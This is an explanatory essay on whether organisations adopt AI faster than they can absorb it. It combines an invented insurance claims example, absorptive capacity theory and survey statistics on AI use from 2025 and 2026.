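# Does AI adoption outpace what organisations can absorb? Effects on process, skills and culture

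## What the argument claims

The debate is about how fast companies and public bodies should adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Adoption can mean that staff have access to AI tools, that they use them, or that the organisation has redesigned work around them, and a claim may be true in one of these senses but not in another. Critics of rapid deployment argue that organisations can buy access in weeks but need far longer to learn to use AI well. They add that organisations that build their work around one AI product while cutting skilled staff may lose the ability to understand, check or repair that work.

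### An insurance claims team

An invented home insurer has a claims team of forty handlers, twenty of whom have done the job for more than ten years. When a customer reports storm damage, a handler checks that the policy covers it, works out the cause, sends a surveyor if the sum is large, looks for signs of fraud and decides how much to pay. A colleague then approves the payment. These steps make up the team's process. Some of the process is written in a manual, but much of it is habit, such as walking over to ask a senior colleague about an odd case.

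The insurer buys an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps with limited human input. The agent reads the customer's report, looks up the policy, checks the date against weather records, screens for fraud and proposes a payment or a refusal, which a handler then approves. Simple claims that used to take a week now take a day. Because of this, the insurer offers redundancy, and ten of the twenty experienced handlers accept it.

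The figures stay good until a windy winter. Claims come in for damaged roofs on one hillside estate, and the agent proposes refusing them because the nearest weather station recorded no storm. One of the handlers who left knew that the station sits in a sheltered valley and underestimates the wind on that hillside, and used to send a surveyor rather than refuse such claims. No file records this. The remaining handlers approve the refusals, customers complain, and the staff who answer the complaints cannot defend the decisions or say what went wrong.

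That handler had tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down and may be unable to state fully. *The Tacit Dimension*, by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". It matters to the insurer whether the know-how was merely unwritten or hard to write down at all. An hour's interview would have captured the fact about the weather station. The handler's sense that a caller's story is inconsistent would have been much harder to write down, and a junior might have needed months at the next desk to learn it.

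The team as a whole had an organisational capability, a dependable ability to settle claims correctly and on time. The economist Sidney Winter (2003) defines a capability as a high-level routine, or a collection of them, that gives managers options for producing a particular kind of output. By a routine he means learned behaviour that follows a strong pattern. Wolfgang Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, instead defines capability as a durable human ability to interpret, maintain, adapt and improve complex systems. Under Winter's definition, an agent that runs the claims team's routine may preserve some of its capability, but under Rohde's, the departures reduce that capability however good the agent is.

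Real insurers have done something like each half of the example. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Seven specialised AI agents check the cover, match the claim to a weather event, screen for fraud, work out the payment and write a summary, and a person then decides whether to pay. The chief executive of Travelers, a large American insurer, told analysts that the company's claim call centres had a third fewer people and that four centres would become two, according to Carrier Management (2026). Allianz also plans to cut up to 1,800 jobs at its travel insurance arm as it brings in AI, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). The invented case is harsher because the experienced handlers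 are the ones who go.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a system an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses four working tests without settling the question. The system must do most of its task without continuous input from a user. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice means making at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things in the world, for instance by writing to a computer. It must also handle loosely specified instructions across related tasks. The claims agent is an agent in the ordinary sense, but the index would exclude it because it leaves out products built for a single trade.

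### The six premises

Critics put the argument in different ways. Laid out in full, it has six premises.

1. Using AI well takes organisational capability, and that capability builds slowly. The insurer can buy the agent in a month, but handlers need many claims, including some that go wrong, to learn which proposals deserve a second look.
2. Deployment is running ahead of that capability. This is a claim about the present state of many organisations, so one badly run insurer cannot establish it.
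3. Speeding up single steps without redesigning the process moves the trouble elsewhere. If the agent prepares a file in minutes, files pile up in front of whoever approves payments, or the errors surface later as complaints.
4. Building work around one product creates technology dependence, the state in which staff can no longer do the work without one particular product or supplier. After two years the team's forms, records and habits fit the agent, and a price rise or a change in the underlying model affects every claim.
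5. Removing skilled staff removes knowledge that the organisation holds nowhere else, such as what the handler knew about the weather station.
6. Together these erode the organisation's understanding of its own work, and its culture with it. New handlers no longer learn by asking senior ones, and approving the agent's proposal becomes the normal way to work.

A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. For example, someone who believes that capability builds slowly might conclude that an organisation should start sooner, since it has more to learn. Speeding up one step of a process can also cause problems in later steps even if nobody loses a job. The sixth premise makes the argument alarming, and it needs the most support because it is a prediction about what happens when an organisation depends on AI and loses staff at the same time.

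### A mild form and a strong form

The mild form of the argument is advice about pace. Rachel Coldicutt's *FOMO is not a strategy* (2024) draws on a year of work with non-technical organisations through her consultancy, Careful Industries. She found a small group of enthusiasts, few attempts to redesign whole systems, and gains that went more to individuals than to organisations. A person who saves ten minutes on a dull task does not necessarily have a more productive day, and personal shortcuts rarely spread because colleagues like to work in their own ways. Hardly anyone has a reason to shrink their own job until it looks dispensable, or to take on more responsibility for the same pay. Coldicutt calls such habits "natural rate limiters" on adoption, and by adoption she mostly means use. She concludes that technology works best when an organisation introduces it in tune with its existing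 culture and routines.

She acknowledges that she studied few organisations and that her scepticism may lead her to look for flaws. She also expected things to differ in logistics, software and accounting, where data are structured and tasks repeat. Insurance claims are somewhat similar, and large insurers have since gone well beyond personal shortcuts. Travelers' chief executive said in January 2026 that more than half of the company's claims were eligible for straight-through processing, in which software settles a claim from end to end, and that customers chose it about two-thirds of the time.

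The mild form of the argument is somewhat reassuring. If staff habits limit how much AI is used, buying too many licences wastes money but does little damage. However, habits limit use only while staff have discretion over how they do their jobs. In the claims team, the insurer built the agent into the process itself, then let go of ten of the people whose habits might have slowed its use.

Coldicutt has since moved some way towards the stronger position. In *"I've got an idea!" On pluralism and resisting deskilling*, Coldicutt (2026) describes handing work to a language model as a choice not to invest in one's own learning. She thinks that choice is sometimes fine, just as driving instead of walking is. She is concerned there with what individuals can do, which is only part of what an organisation knows.

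*The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) takes a position between the two forms. It argues that because tools are designed for solo use, each worker may become more productive, but the organisation does not collect or share what its workers learn. On this account, organisations fail to gain capability, whereas the strong form holds that they lose capability they already have.

Rohde explains the argument's mechanism in five steps. First, AI produces plausible output that appears to substitute for human work. Second, managers and policymakers infer from the output that AI has replaced the capability behind it. Third, organisations hire less, run leaner teams and rely more on outside platforms. Fourth, unmeasured problems build up as staff spend more time on verification, tacit knowledge disappears, and fewer juniors come up through apprenticeship. Fifth, across many firms, these decisions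 make organisations less resilient, leave fewer ways into skilled work and concentrate power. Rohde calls the early misreading "masking" and the later loss "erosion". In the claims team, masking occurs in the quarter when simple claims settle in a day and the redundancies look justified, and erosion shows in the winter.

The paper is a conceptual synthesis and, as Rohde says, contains no new data. He draws on studies by others, mostly of AI coding tools between 2023 and 2025, and extends the pattern to other trades by analogy. One of the studies, a 2025 randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, found that experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% is of little use as a guide to current tools. The programmers' mistaken belief is more relevant to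 his argument, because masking requires that kind of misjudgement.

Better models also weaken part of the argument. Rohde doubts that AI will become reliable enough to replace staff on a large scale, but the more reliable it becomes, the less of a mistake the second step is. A manager who concludes that the agent can settle claims may be right. The fourth step holds, at least in part, because a handler who approves three years of correct proposals may still not learn how to settle a claim. Whether that matters depends on how often the organisation will need someone who can. Rohde accepts that AI helps where it complements skilled people, where human review stays in place and where tasks are well bounded, but he objects to using it to replace people.

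The main opposing view is that companies outside the AI laboratories are moving too slowly and will lose ground to competitors that do not wait. The board adviser Ryan McManus sets it out in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, a *Fortune* commentary under the byline of Lichtenberg (2026). On this view, a shortage of skilled people is a reason to train people faster, and some apparent caution is self-protection.

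### What would count as evidence

Comparing organisations that adopted the same tools at different times would test whether capability builds slowly. If late starters with large budgets catch up within months, the premise is wrong. Allianz took Project Nemo live in under 100 days, which looks like a counterexample, though the company deliberately limited it to one simple kind of claim. Travelers' chief executive credits a decade of earlier technology work and says that AI "amplifies existing strength", but he was talking to investors and had good reason to present his company's lead as hard to copy. Winter's account is consistent with both cases. Patterned capability usually takes costly investment, but a firm can also change by solving problems ad hoc, which is sometimes the better choice. Research on absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside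 knowledge, bears most directly on the question.

Showing that AI deployment is outpacing organisations' readiness requires measuring both, and a rising count of licences measures only deployment. Staff cuts that come before results would be a sign of the gap. Snape (2026), in *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*, reports research on such cuts by the consultancy Gartner. About 80% of organisations that had piloted or deployed what Gartner calls autonomous business capabilities had cut staff, and those with strong returns had cut at almost the same rate as those with modest or negative ones. The cuts were therefore not closely tied to returns, though this does not establish that they did harm. Evidence that returns rise in step with use would count against the premise that deployment is outpacing readiness.

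Testing the premise about single steps requires a measure of the whole process, from the customer's first report to a payment that nobody reopens. OpenAI (2026) reports that 85–90% of customers who use Travelers' AI voice assistant complete their claim filing with it. This is a vendor's figure for one step and doesn't show what happens to the claims afterwards. Allianz's figures are more useful. The company says that Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80%, which counts against the premise for small and simple claims. But the agents finish in under five minutes, while the whole claim still takes hours or a day. Most of the remaining wait is therefore outside the automated steps, as we would expect if the premise were true.

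Dependence is easier to test than the rest. An organisation can switch the product off for a week and see whether work continues, or work out what it would cost to move to another supplier. Low switching costs would undermine the premise. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so an insurer that changes its agent may keep the same model. Customers have some protection, though, if their supplier can swap one family for another.

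Knowledge loss should show up in unusual cases, so average handling time is a poor measure of it. Good evidence would include error rates on rare claims before and after staff leave, or a firm having to rehire people, as Ford did with veteran engineers after its automated quality systems disappointed. The premise would weaken if interviews and records preserved what leavers knew, or if AI let juniors acquire it faster. Snape (2026), in *Can AI turn a three-year claims adjuster into a 20-year veteran?*, reports that the claims chief of the insurer MSIG USA thinks technology could dramatically speed up adjusters' development, but this has yet to be shown. *When Not to Automate* (2026) offers a way to rank roles before anyone leaves. Its score for the erosion of tacit knowledge is 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality, so a role that can be fully written down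 scores zero on the first term. The score can help identify where to look for damage, but confirming the damage requires evidence from the months after a departure.

Loss of understanding is the hardest of the six to observe, because output can stay high while it happens. Researchers would have to ask staff to explain past decisions, find a planted error, or work a batch of claims without the agent, and repeat this a year later. Steady scores would count against the premise. The effect on culture is also hard to isolate, since redundancies damage morale and trust with or without AI. A fair test would compare four kinds of team: one with the agent and its full staff, one that lost people and got no agent, one with both changes, and one with neither. If the sixth premise is right, the team with both changes will do worse than expected from the separate effects of the agent and the departures.

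## Absorptive capacity and why it builds slowly

The first of the six premises is that using AI well takes organisational capability, and that this capability builds slowly. The theory behind it comes from research on innovation in the 1980s. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, set out to explain why some firms gain more than others from outside ideas. They argued that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge, depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects.

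### What a firm has to know already

Cohen and Levinthal start with how individuals learn. People remember a new fact by linking it to things they already know, so those who know a subject well learn more of it faster. They cite an experiment in which students who had learned the programming language Pascal then learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also stress effort, citing work on problem solving which suggested that learners who stop practising one type of problem too early carry little over to the next. On this account, an afternoon's introduction to a new tool does little for somebody who doesn't know the work.

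Prior knowledge also helps people judge what is worth taking in. When the invented insurer's agent proposes refusing a storm claim, an experienced handler may notice that the weather record does not fit the damage, while a newcomer has no reason to doubt the proposal.

Firms acquire some of this knowledge as a by-product of other work. Cohen and Levinthal cite earlier research showing that firms that do their own research and development (R&D) make better use of other people's findings. They add that production experience helps manufacturers see which processes they could automate, and how. This is a problem for the insurer, because the ten experienced handlers who took redundancy were probably among the people best able to tell it which parts of claims work to automate.

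### More than the sum of skilled employees

A firm's absorptive capacity depends on that of its employees, but Cohen and Levinthal argue that it is not simply the sum of theirs. Someone has to pass knowledge from where it enters the firm to the people who can use it. Some firms rely on a "gatekeeper", a specialist who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. Those colleagues still need enough background to understand the explanation, and everyone needs to know who else in the firm knows what. If the insurer hires an AI expert who has never settled a claim, and none of the handlers can understand what the expert tells them, the firm can do little more than before.

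Colleagues who all know the same things talk easily but tend to miss ideas from outside, while colleagues with no shared background cannot pass on what they find. Cohen and Levinthal therefore favour partial overlap in what colleagues know. They also think a single gatekeeper works badly when a technology changes fast and nobody knows where in the firm a new idea will prove useful. In that case, the firm does better to expose a broad range of staff to outside developments.

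A firm in a hurry might try to buy absorptive capacity by hiring people, paying consultants or acquiring another company. Cohen and Levinthal thought this would have limited effect where the new knowledge has to fit the firm's other activities. Much of the knowledge needed is about the firm's own procedures, needs and relationships, and a good part of that is tacit, so newcomers learn it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study in which new technical staff took considerable time to become useful to their organisations.

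The theory also implies that a lapse in investment can do lasting harm. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new information in that field, however valuable it is. One reason is that a firm with little knowledge of a field cannot recognise the early signs that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to invest. The other is that knowledge makes further learning cheaper, so a firm that skipped the early stages must pay more to reach the same level later. Investing may therefore look unattractive even after the firm notices what it missed. Both advocates and critics of faster AI adoption can use this argument.

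The evidence in the 1990 paper is narrower than the theory. If R&D builds absorptive capacity as well as producing inventions, firms should spend more on R&D where outside knowledge is harder to learn from. Cohen and Levinthal tested this on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using R&D spending from 1975 to 1977. They assumed that basic science is harder for firms to learn from than applied science, since researchers in applied fields work closer to firms' needs. As predicted, spending rose more with the relevance of basic science than with that of applied science. But they had no direct measure of how hard learning was, and they did not test lockout, which they supported with reasoning and examples, such as the firms that left the calculator industry when it moved from electromechanical to electronic devices.

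In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's earlier investment in learning makes no difference if people can take in outside knowledge without special expertise. They expected learning to be harder when the knowledge is complex, unwritten or produced without the firm's needs in mind, and when the field moves quickly. AI products are easy to learn in one respect, because staff can give a chat assistant instructions in ordinary English on their first day. They are harder in other respects, because a general-purpose model has no built-in information about the hillside estates a particular insurer covers, and the field moves so fast that keeping up with it is a job in itself.

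### Potential, readiness and skill

An organisation can take in knowledge without doing much with it. In *Minds and machines*, Pedota (2026) recounts how Zahra and George (2002) separated potential absorptive capacity, the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, from realised absorptive capacity, the ability to transform that knowledge and exploit it in the firm's operations. The organisations Coldicutt studied had a few keen AI users but hardly any redesigned systems, so they had some potential capacity and little realised capacity. When a company reports that most of its staff have completed AI training, it is describing potential absorptive capacity.

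Consultants and managers more often talk about AI readiness, which usually means that an organisation has the data, budget, rules and skills to begin. Readiness describes a firm's state at one moment and for one technology, whereas absorptive capacity is a continuing ability to learn, which the firm needs again whenever the technology changes. A firm could pass a readiness check in January and be unable to work out in June what a much better model means for its business.

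Digital maturity is how far an organisation has moved its records, tools and working methods onto computers. It helps because an AI agent cannot check a policy that exists only on paper. But an insurer with well-kept databases may still have nobody who can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

Absorptive capacity is most easily confused with individual skill, because organisations learn through people. In a review for the Wharton School, Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) separate the two levels. They place the redesign of processes, roles and routines at the organisational level, and trust in the tool, fear of job loss and personal traits such as openness at the individual level. Training programmes work mainly on individuals, so an insurer could train all forty claims handlers and still send every claim through the same steps as before.

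### The cost of hurrying

Cohen and Levinthal explain why learning builds on earlier learning. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, explain why spending more can fail to speed it up. A firm cannot buy some advantages, such as a reputation for quality or the trust of customers, and has to accumulate them over time. They compare this process to filling a bathtub, where the water is the firm's stock of know-how, the tap is its current spending, and a leak is know-how going out of date. A manager can change spending immediately, but the stock of know-how changes only gradually.

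Time compression diseconomies are the loss in results when a firm squeezes the same effort into less time. Dierickx and Cool introduce them with a joke in which a British lord tells an American visitor that a fine lawn takes good soil, good seed and five centuries of regular watering and mowing. They also suggest that students on a one-year MBA may learn less than those on a two-year course, even if the school doubles every input except time. They cite studies in which "crash" R&D programmes typically achieved less than programmes that spent money at a lower rate for proportionally longer.

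Suppose the capability a firm gains in a quarter equals the square root of what it spends that quarter. A firm that spends 4 units in each of four quarters gains 2 each time and ends the year with 8. A firm that spends all 16 units in one quarter gains 4, half as much for the same money. A late starter that wanted to gain 8 in one quarter would have to spend 64, four times what the steady firm spent over the year.

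The square root is an assumption that represents diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of spending within a quarter adds less than the one before. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* contains a formal model in which diminishing returns also make a resource cost more the faster a firm develops it. The size of the penalty for hurrying depends on the curve. If capability grew in direct proportion to spending, there would be no penalty. If it grew with spending raised to the power 0.9, the hurried firm would end with about 12 units and the steady one with about 14, a difference that many managers would happily accept in exchange for speed.

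The example leaves out several other things:

- **Earlier learning does not help later learning.** Dierickx and Cool think that firms with a large stock of know-how often find it easier to add more, as Cohen and Levinthal do. Including this would favour the steady firm, which has three quarters of experience to build on.
- **Nothing fades.** If a quarter of the stock leaked away between one quarter and the next, the steady firm would end the year with about 5.5 units. A firm that did everything in the last quarter would still have 4, so the gap would narrow. Some knowledge about AI does fade quickly, because a trick for getting good answers from one model may be useless with its successor.
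- **Having capability early is worth nothing extra.** A firm that spends all 16 units in the first quarter leads by 4 to 2 at the end of it, and the steady firm draws level only in the summer. If a rival is about to take the market in spring, hurrying may be the right choice.
- **Money is the only constraint.** An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* also lists cycle time and limits on absorption among the things that shape the cost of haste. A claims team meets a bad winter once a year, however much the insurer spends on training in June.

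Dierickx and Cool warn in a footnote that many assets do not build up in this way. Their paper therefore gives a reason to suspect that AI capability takes time to build, but evidence is needed to show whether it does.

### Evidence from firms that use AI

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from Britain. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether well-run firms are more likely to use AI. It uses the Management and Expectations Survey, which the Office for National Statistics sends to British firms with at least ten employees outside farming, finance and the public sector. The economists computed a management score between 0 and 1 from each firm's answers to 16 questions about how it improves its processes, tracks performance, sets targets, and trains and promotes staff. They then compared the firm's 2020 score with whether it used AI in its processes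 or methods in 2023, which is the study's measure of adoption. Because the score was taken three years earlier, it is unlikely to reflect improvements in management caused by AI.

Coyle and colleagues' main sample has 1,292 firms. Just under a third used AI, and the rest said that AI was applicable to their business but that they had neither tested nor used it. After allowing for size, industry, age, region and productivity, the coefficient on the management score was 0.263, which implies that a firm with a perfect score would be 26 percentage points more likely to use AI than a firm with a score of zero. Real firms differ much less than that, and a gap of one standard deviation (0.163) goes with a difference of about 4 points. When the researchers matched firms in the better-managed half with similar firms in the other half, the difference was between 5 and 10 points, depending on the method.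 The link is real but modest, and the model leaves nearly all the variation in who uses AI unexplained.

Setting targets and tracking performance indicators accounted for most of the link between management practices and AI adoption. The coefficients for continuous improvement and for employment practices, which include training, were smaller and not statistically significant. Those practices are the closest to learning, so the result does not fit easily with the theory of absorptive capacity. Digital maturity may also explain part of the link. When Coyle and colleagues allowed for how many kinds of data analysis a firm used, the coefficient for performance indicators fell from 0.219 to 0.137 and was no longer statistically significant, although the one for targets held up. Digital maturity alone does not usually lead to AI use, however. About 93% of the AI users also used cloud computing,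 but only 11% of the cloud users used AI.

Another finding from Coyle and colleagues fits Cohen and Levinthal's advice about gatekeepers rather well. Among firms with several sites, those that left decisions about new products to headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that let individual sites decide. They suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting uses for AI, but treat this as tentative because firms with very varied sites might both decentralise and experiment more.

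Coyle and colleagues' main finding is that good management predicts the use of AI but not of robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment. That result depends on which firms are included. Half of the firms that answered said that AI was "not applicable" to their business, and the main analysis of each technology leaves out the firms that gave this answer about it. An appendix counts them as non-users instead, and the comparison then looks quite different.

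| Technology | Coefficient on management score, "not applicable" firms left out | Coefficient with those firms counted as non-users |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.263 | 0.206 |
| Cloud computing | 0.115 | 0.299 |
| Specialised software | 0.008 | 0.299 |
| Specialised equipment | 0.023 | 0.163 |
| Robotics | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Management scores predict AI use whether or not firms that answered "not applicable" are included, but AI stands out from other technologies only when those firms are left out. With every firm included, the scores predict the use of cloud computing and specialised software at least as strongly. AI was much rarer, though, so the same number of percentage points is a larger proportional change for it. Which result is right depends on what managers mean by "not applicable". A scaffolding firm may be correct that it has no use for a certain kind of software. A firm might also answer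 this way because nobody there knows enough to see the use, and Cohen and Levinthal expect firms with little absorptive capacity to fail to recognise the value of outside knowledge. Leaving those firms out could remove part of the effect under study.

Coyle and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Some unmeasured quality that makes firms both well managed and keen on AI could account for the association. AI was new in 2023 and the other technologies were mature, so the findings may reflect what it takes to adopt any unfamiliar technology. The survey also closed in March 2024, before most firms had any experience of AI agents.

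The largest limitation for the first premise is that the study observed which firms used AI, not how well they used it. In an appendix comparison, the management score did not distinguish firms that used AI from firms that had only tested it, which gives no support to the idea that good management helps a firm move from trying AI to putting it to work. In Zahra and George's terms, the study provides more evidence about potential absorptive capacity than about realised absorptive capacity. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, conclude that British policymakers should concentrate on helping firms to improve how they are run. That may be good advice, but it would need evidence that better-run firms get more out of AI after they adopt it.

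Hughes, Davies and colleagues looked more directly at the capacity to change in *Beyond the hype*. They interviewed 14 employees and then, in December 2024, surveyed 304 managers recruited through Prolific, an online panel. Managers who thought generative AI was complex used it less, and those who rated their staff's skills highly used it more. Both relationships were weaker where managers said their organisation adapts easily to change. The researchers conclude that an organisation with good routines for change can partly make up for gaps in individual skill, which is close to Cohen and Levinthal's idea.

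The survey is weak support for it, though. Change capacity was measured with only two questions, and the outcome was how often the respondent personally used generative AI, which is a poor guide to what the organisation does. Each respondent supplied both measures on the same day. Change capacity and staff skills were also correlated at about 0.7, so the managers hardly distinguished between them. The two moderating effects added 2.5% and 1.8% to the variation that the model explained. In a small survey with such overlapping measures, effects of that size could easily disappear if the survey were repeated.

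### When AI does some of the learning

All of this research assumes that people do the learning, which Pedota thinks is no longer true. Older information technology, such as databases and shared platforms, helped people find and pass on knowledge. He argues that AI gives a firm a separate way to absorb it, because AI finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data without having to link each new fact to something a person already knows. If he is right, a firm could absorb knowledge even when none of its employees has the background for it.

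He developed this by mapping earlier research on AI and knowledge in firms and then interviewing experts at eight "AI-first" firms. He proposes extending the concept to include firms' efforts to absorb data as well as ideas, their accumulated data as part of their knowledge base, and AI's ability to hold some of the know-how that used to pass only between colleagues. He calls the result a dual learning system, in which people and machines each absorb knowledge in their own way and the firm has to coordinate them.

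The objection is serious. In 1990, a small insurer that received an engineer's report on subsidence and employed nobody who could understand it would have needed to hire or train someone. Today it can ask a model to explain the report, compare it with the policy and list the points in dispute, all in one afternoon. This contradicts Cohen and Levinthal's main claim, at least for knowledge that people have written down. It is compatible with Dierickx and Cool's framework, which notes that a competitor who cannot copy an asset may find a substitute. Canon did this when it designed copiers that needed little servicing, which made part of Xerox's large service network obsolete. AI could also make obsolete some of the expertise that firms have spent decades accumulating.

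Pedota does not conclude that firms can stop learning. The literature he reviews suggests that AI helps a firm absorb knowledge only if the firm already has what he calls AI-relevant knowledge, which includes knowing how to adjust and interpret the systems, organise departments around them, and gather and prepare data. He describes this knowledge and a firm's data as path-dependent, so a firm's history still shapes what it can absorb. He also notes that AI trained on biased or outdated data leads firms to wrong conclusions. He interviewed people at firms that put AI at the centre of their business, which are the most likely to have the necessary knowledge already, so the interviews can suggest how absorption works in such firms but cannot show how common it is elsewhere.

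His revision weakens the claim that capability builds slowly more than the claim that AI requires it. The kind of general expertise found in textbooks, manuals and public code has become much quicker to obtain, and firms that lacked it in 2020 are no longer shut out in the way that Cohen and Levinthal feared. The same is not true of knowledge about the firm's own customers, exceptions and past mistakes. No file recorded the sheltered weather station, so a more capable model would not have had access to that information either. It might have detected that several neighbours had reported similar damage and requested a surveyor. That would have reduced the harm from the missing knowledge, but somebody at the insurer would still have had to understand why the request was reasonable.

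The British study and the survey of managers do not show how quickly capability builds, because both research teams recorded who used AI but did not follow firms over time to see how long they took to become good at it. The argument that capability builds slowly therefore rests on studies of R&D and on reasoning from how people learn. This argument is strongest where success depends on knowledge that only the firm has and on changes to how several departments work together, and weak for tasks with clear limits and good records, such as processing claims for spoiled food at Allianz.

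## Whether adoption is running ahead

Slow learning does no harm if organisations deploy AI no faster than they learn to use it. The second premise is that many now deploy it faster. Whether that is true depends on whether deployment means having access to AI, using it, or redesigning work around it. Use also varies in breadth, meaning the number of departments or tasks it reaches. Access can outpace learning much more easily than redesign can, because redesign can occupy managers for months.

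Analysts at Brookings, an American policy institute, similarly distinguish how many firms and workers adopt AI from how deeply it changes their work. They also warn that the capabilities of leading AI systems are growing faster than organisations are changing. This does not show that adoption is outpacing what organisations can absorb, because a firm that ignores a powerful new model falls further behind what AI can do without deploying anything it cannot handle.

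### Access and use

Payments are the most direct measure of access. Ramp, an American company that sells payment cards and expense software, has data on more than 85,000 businesses. In September 2026, 55.9% of them paid for an AI product, according to *AI adoption in 2026* by the venture investor Benaich (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes a steady rise since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. However, payment records miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses, and Ramp's customers may be keener on new software than the average business.

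The main official source on AI use is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau contacts a sample of 1.2 million businesses in rotation and publishes results every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses extra questions about AI from the winter of 2025–26, which about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. It found that 18% of firms had used AI in a business function during the previous two weeks, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

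AI use has since risen from 17.3% of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% at the start of November. These are Census figures, tabulated in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a healthcare AI consultancy.

These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the measured share jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The new wording therefore added roughly as many percentage points as the next ten months of growth did. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau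 and "Super Intelligence"*). The share was 24.2% in the first survey with this wording, so the new name seems to have confused few people.

Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed (2026) describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares what firms expected with what they did six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Firms do not appear to be rushing into AI, although a firm can follow its plan and still be unprepared.

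*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. It surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for only 1.5 hours on average.

Surveys of workers fall between the two. In November 2025, about 41% of the American workforce used generative AI at work and 12% used it daily, according to a household survey cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees, in which the share who used AI frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. Since 2024, most of that growth has come from occasional users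 becoming frequent ones, and these people have had some time to learn.

| What counts as adoption | Who supplied the data | Date | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for an AI product that month | US businesses in Ramp's records | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | US employers, each counting once | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
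| The same, in proportion to employees | US employers | Winter 2025–26 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The firm uses AI | Executives in four countries | Winter 2025–26 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Using generative AI at work | US workers | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 1,719 respondents to McKinsey in 97 countries | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

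### Why 18% and 69% can both be right

Most people work for large firms, although most firms are small. Suppose an economy has 95 firms with 5 employees each and five firms with 200 each. If 15 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, only 19% of firms use it, but those firms employ 875 of the 1,475 workers, or 59%.

The real American economy is even more lopsided. According to Allen, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of workers. About 90% of the businesses that answer the Census survey have fewer than 50 employees, which is close to the true mix. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, the American part of *Firm Data on AI*, includes many more large firms, and only 38% of its respondents have fewer than 50 employees. It estimates that 78% of the workforce works for firms that use AI.

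Allen thinks these differences in sampling and weighting are probably the biggest reason the estimates vary. They cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the share rose from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's figure for the same winter.

Other differences must account for the rest, and Allen suggests several. The Census question covers the past two weeks and grew out of one meant to capture significant use, so respondents may leave out a few emails drafted with a chat assistant. Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than Census respondents, 10–11% of whom answered that they did not know. Executives may also feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. The definition of AI matters too, since the share in the Atlanta Fed's survey fell from 78% to 54% when the question covered only language models.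 The Census Bureau's low response rate could push its estimate in either direction.

The Census figure is therefore the better estimate of how many American firms use AI. The executives' figure is closer to the share of people whose employer uses AI somewhere, and Allen treats it as an upper bound on access. Neither figure is a good measure of how much work depends on AI.

### Breadth and redesign

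Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. The Census questions covered 15 functions, and 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Most firms also limited generative AI to three or fewer kinds of task, of which writing and editing was by far the most common. These counts make small firms' use of AI look narrower than it is, since a business with four employees may have only three functions.

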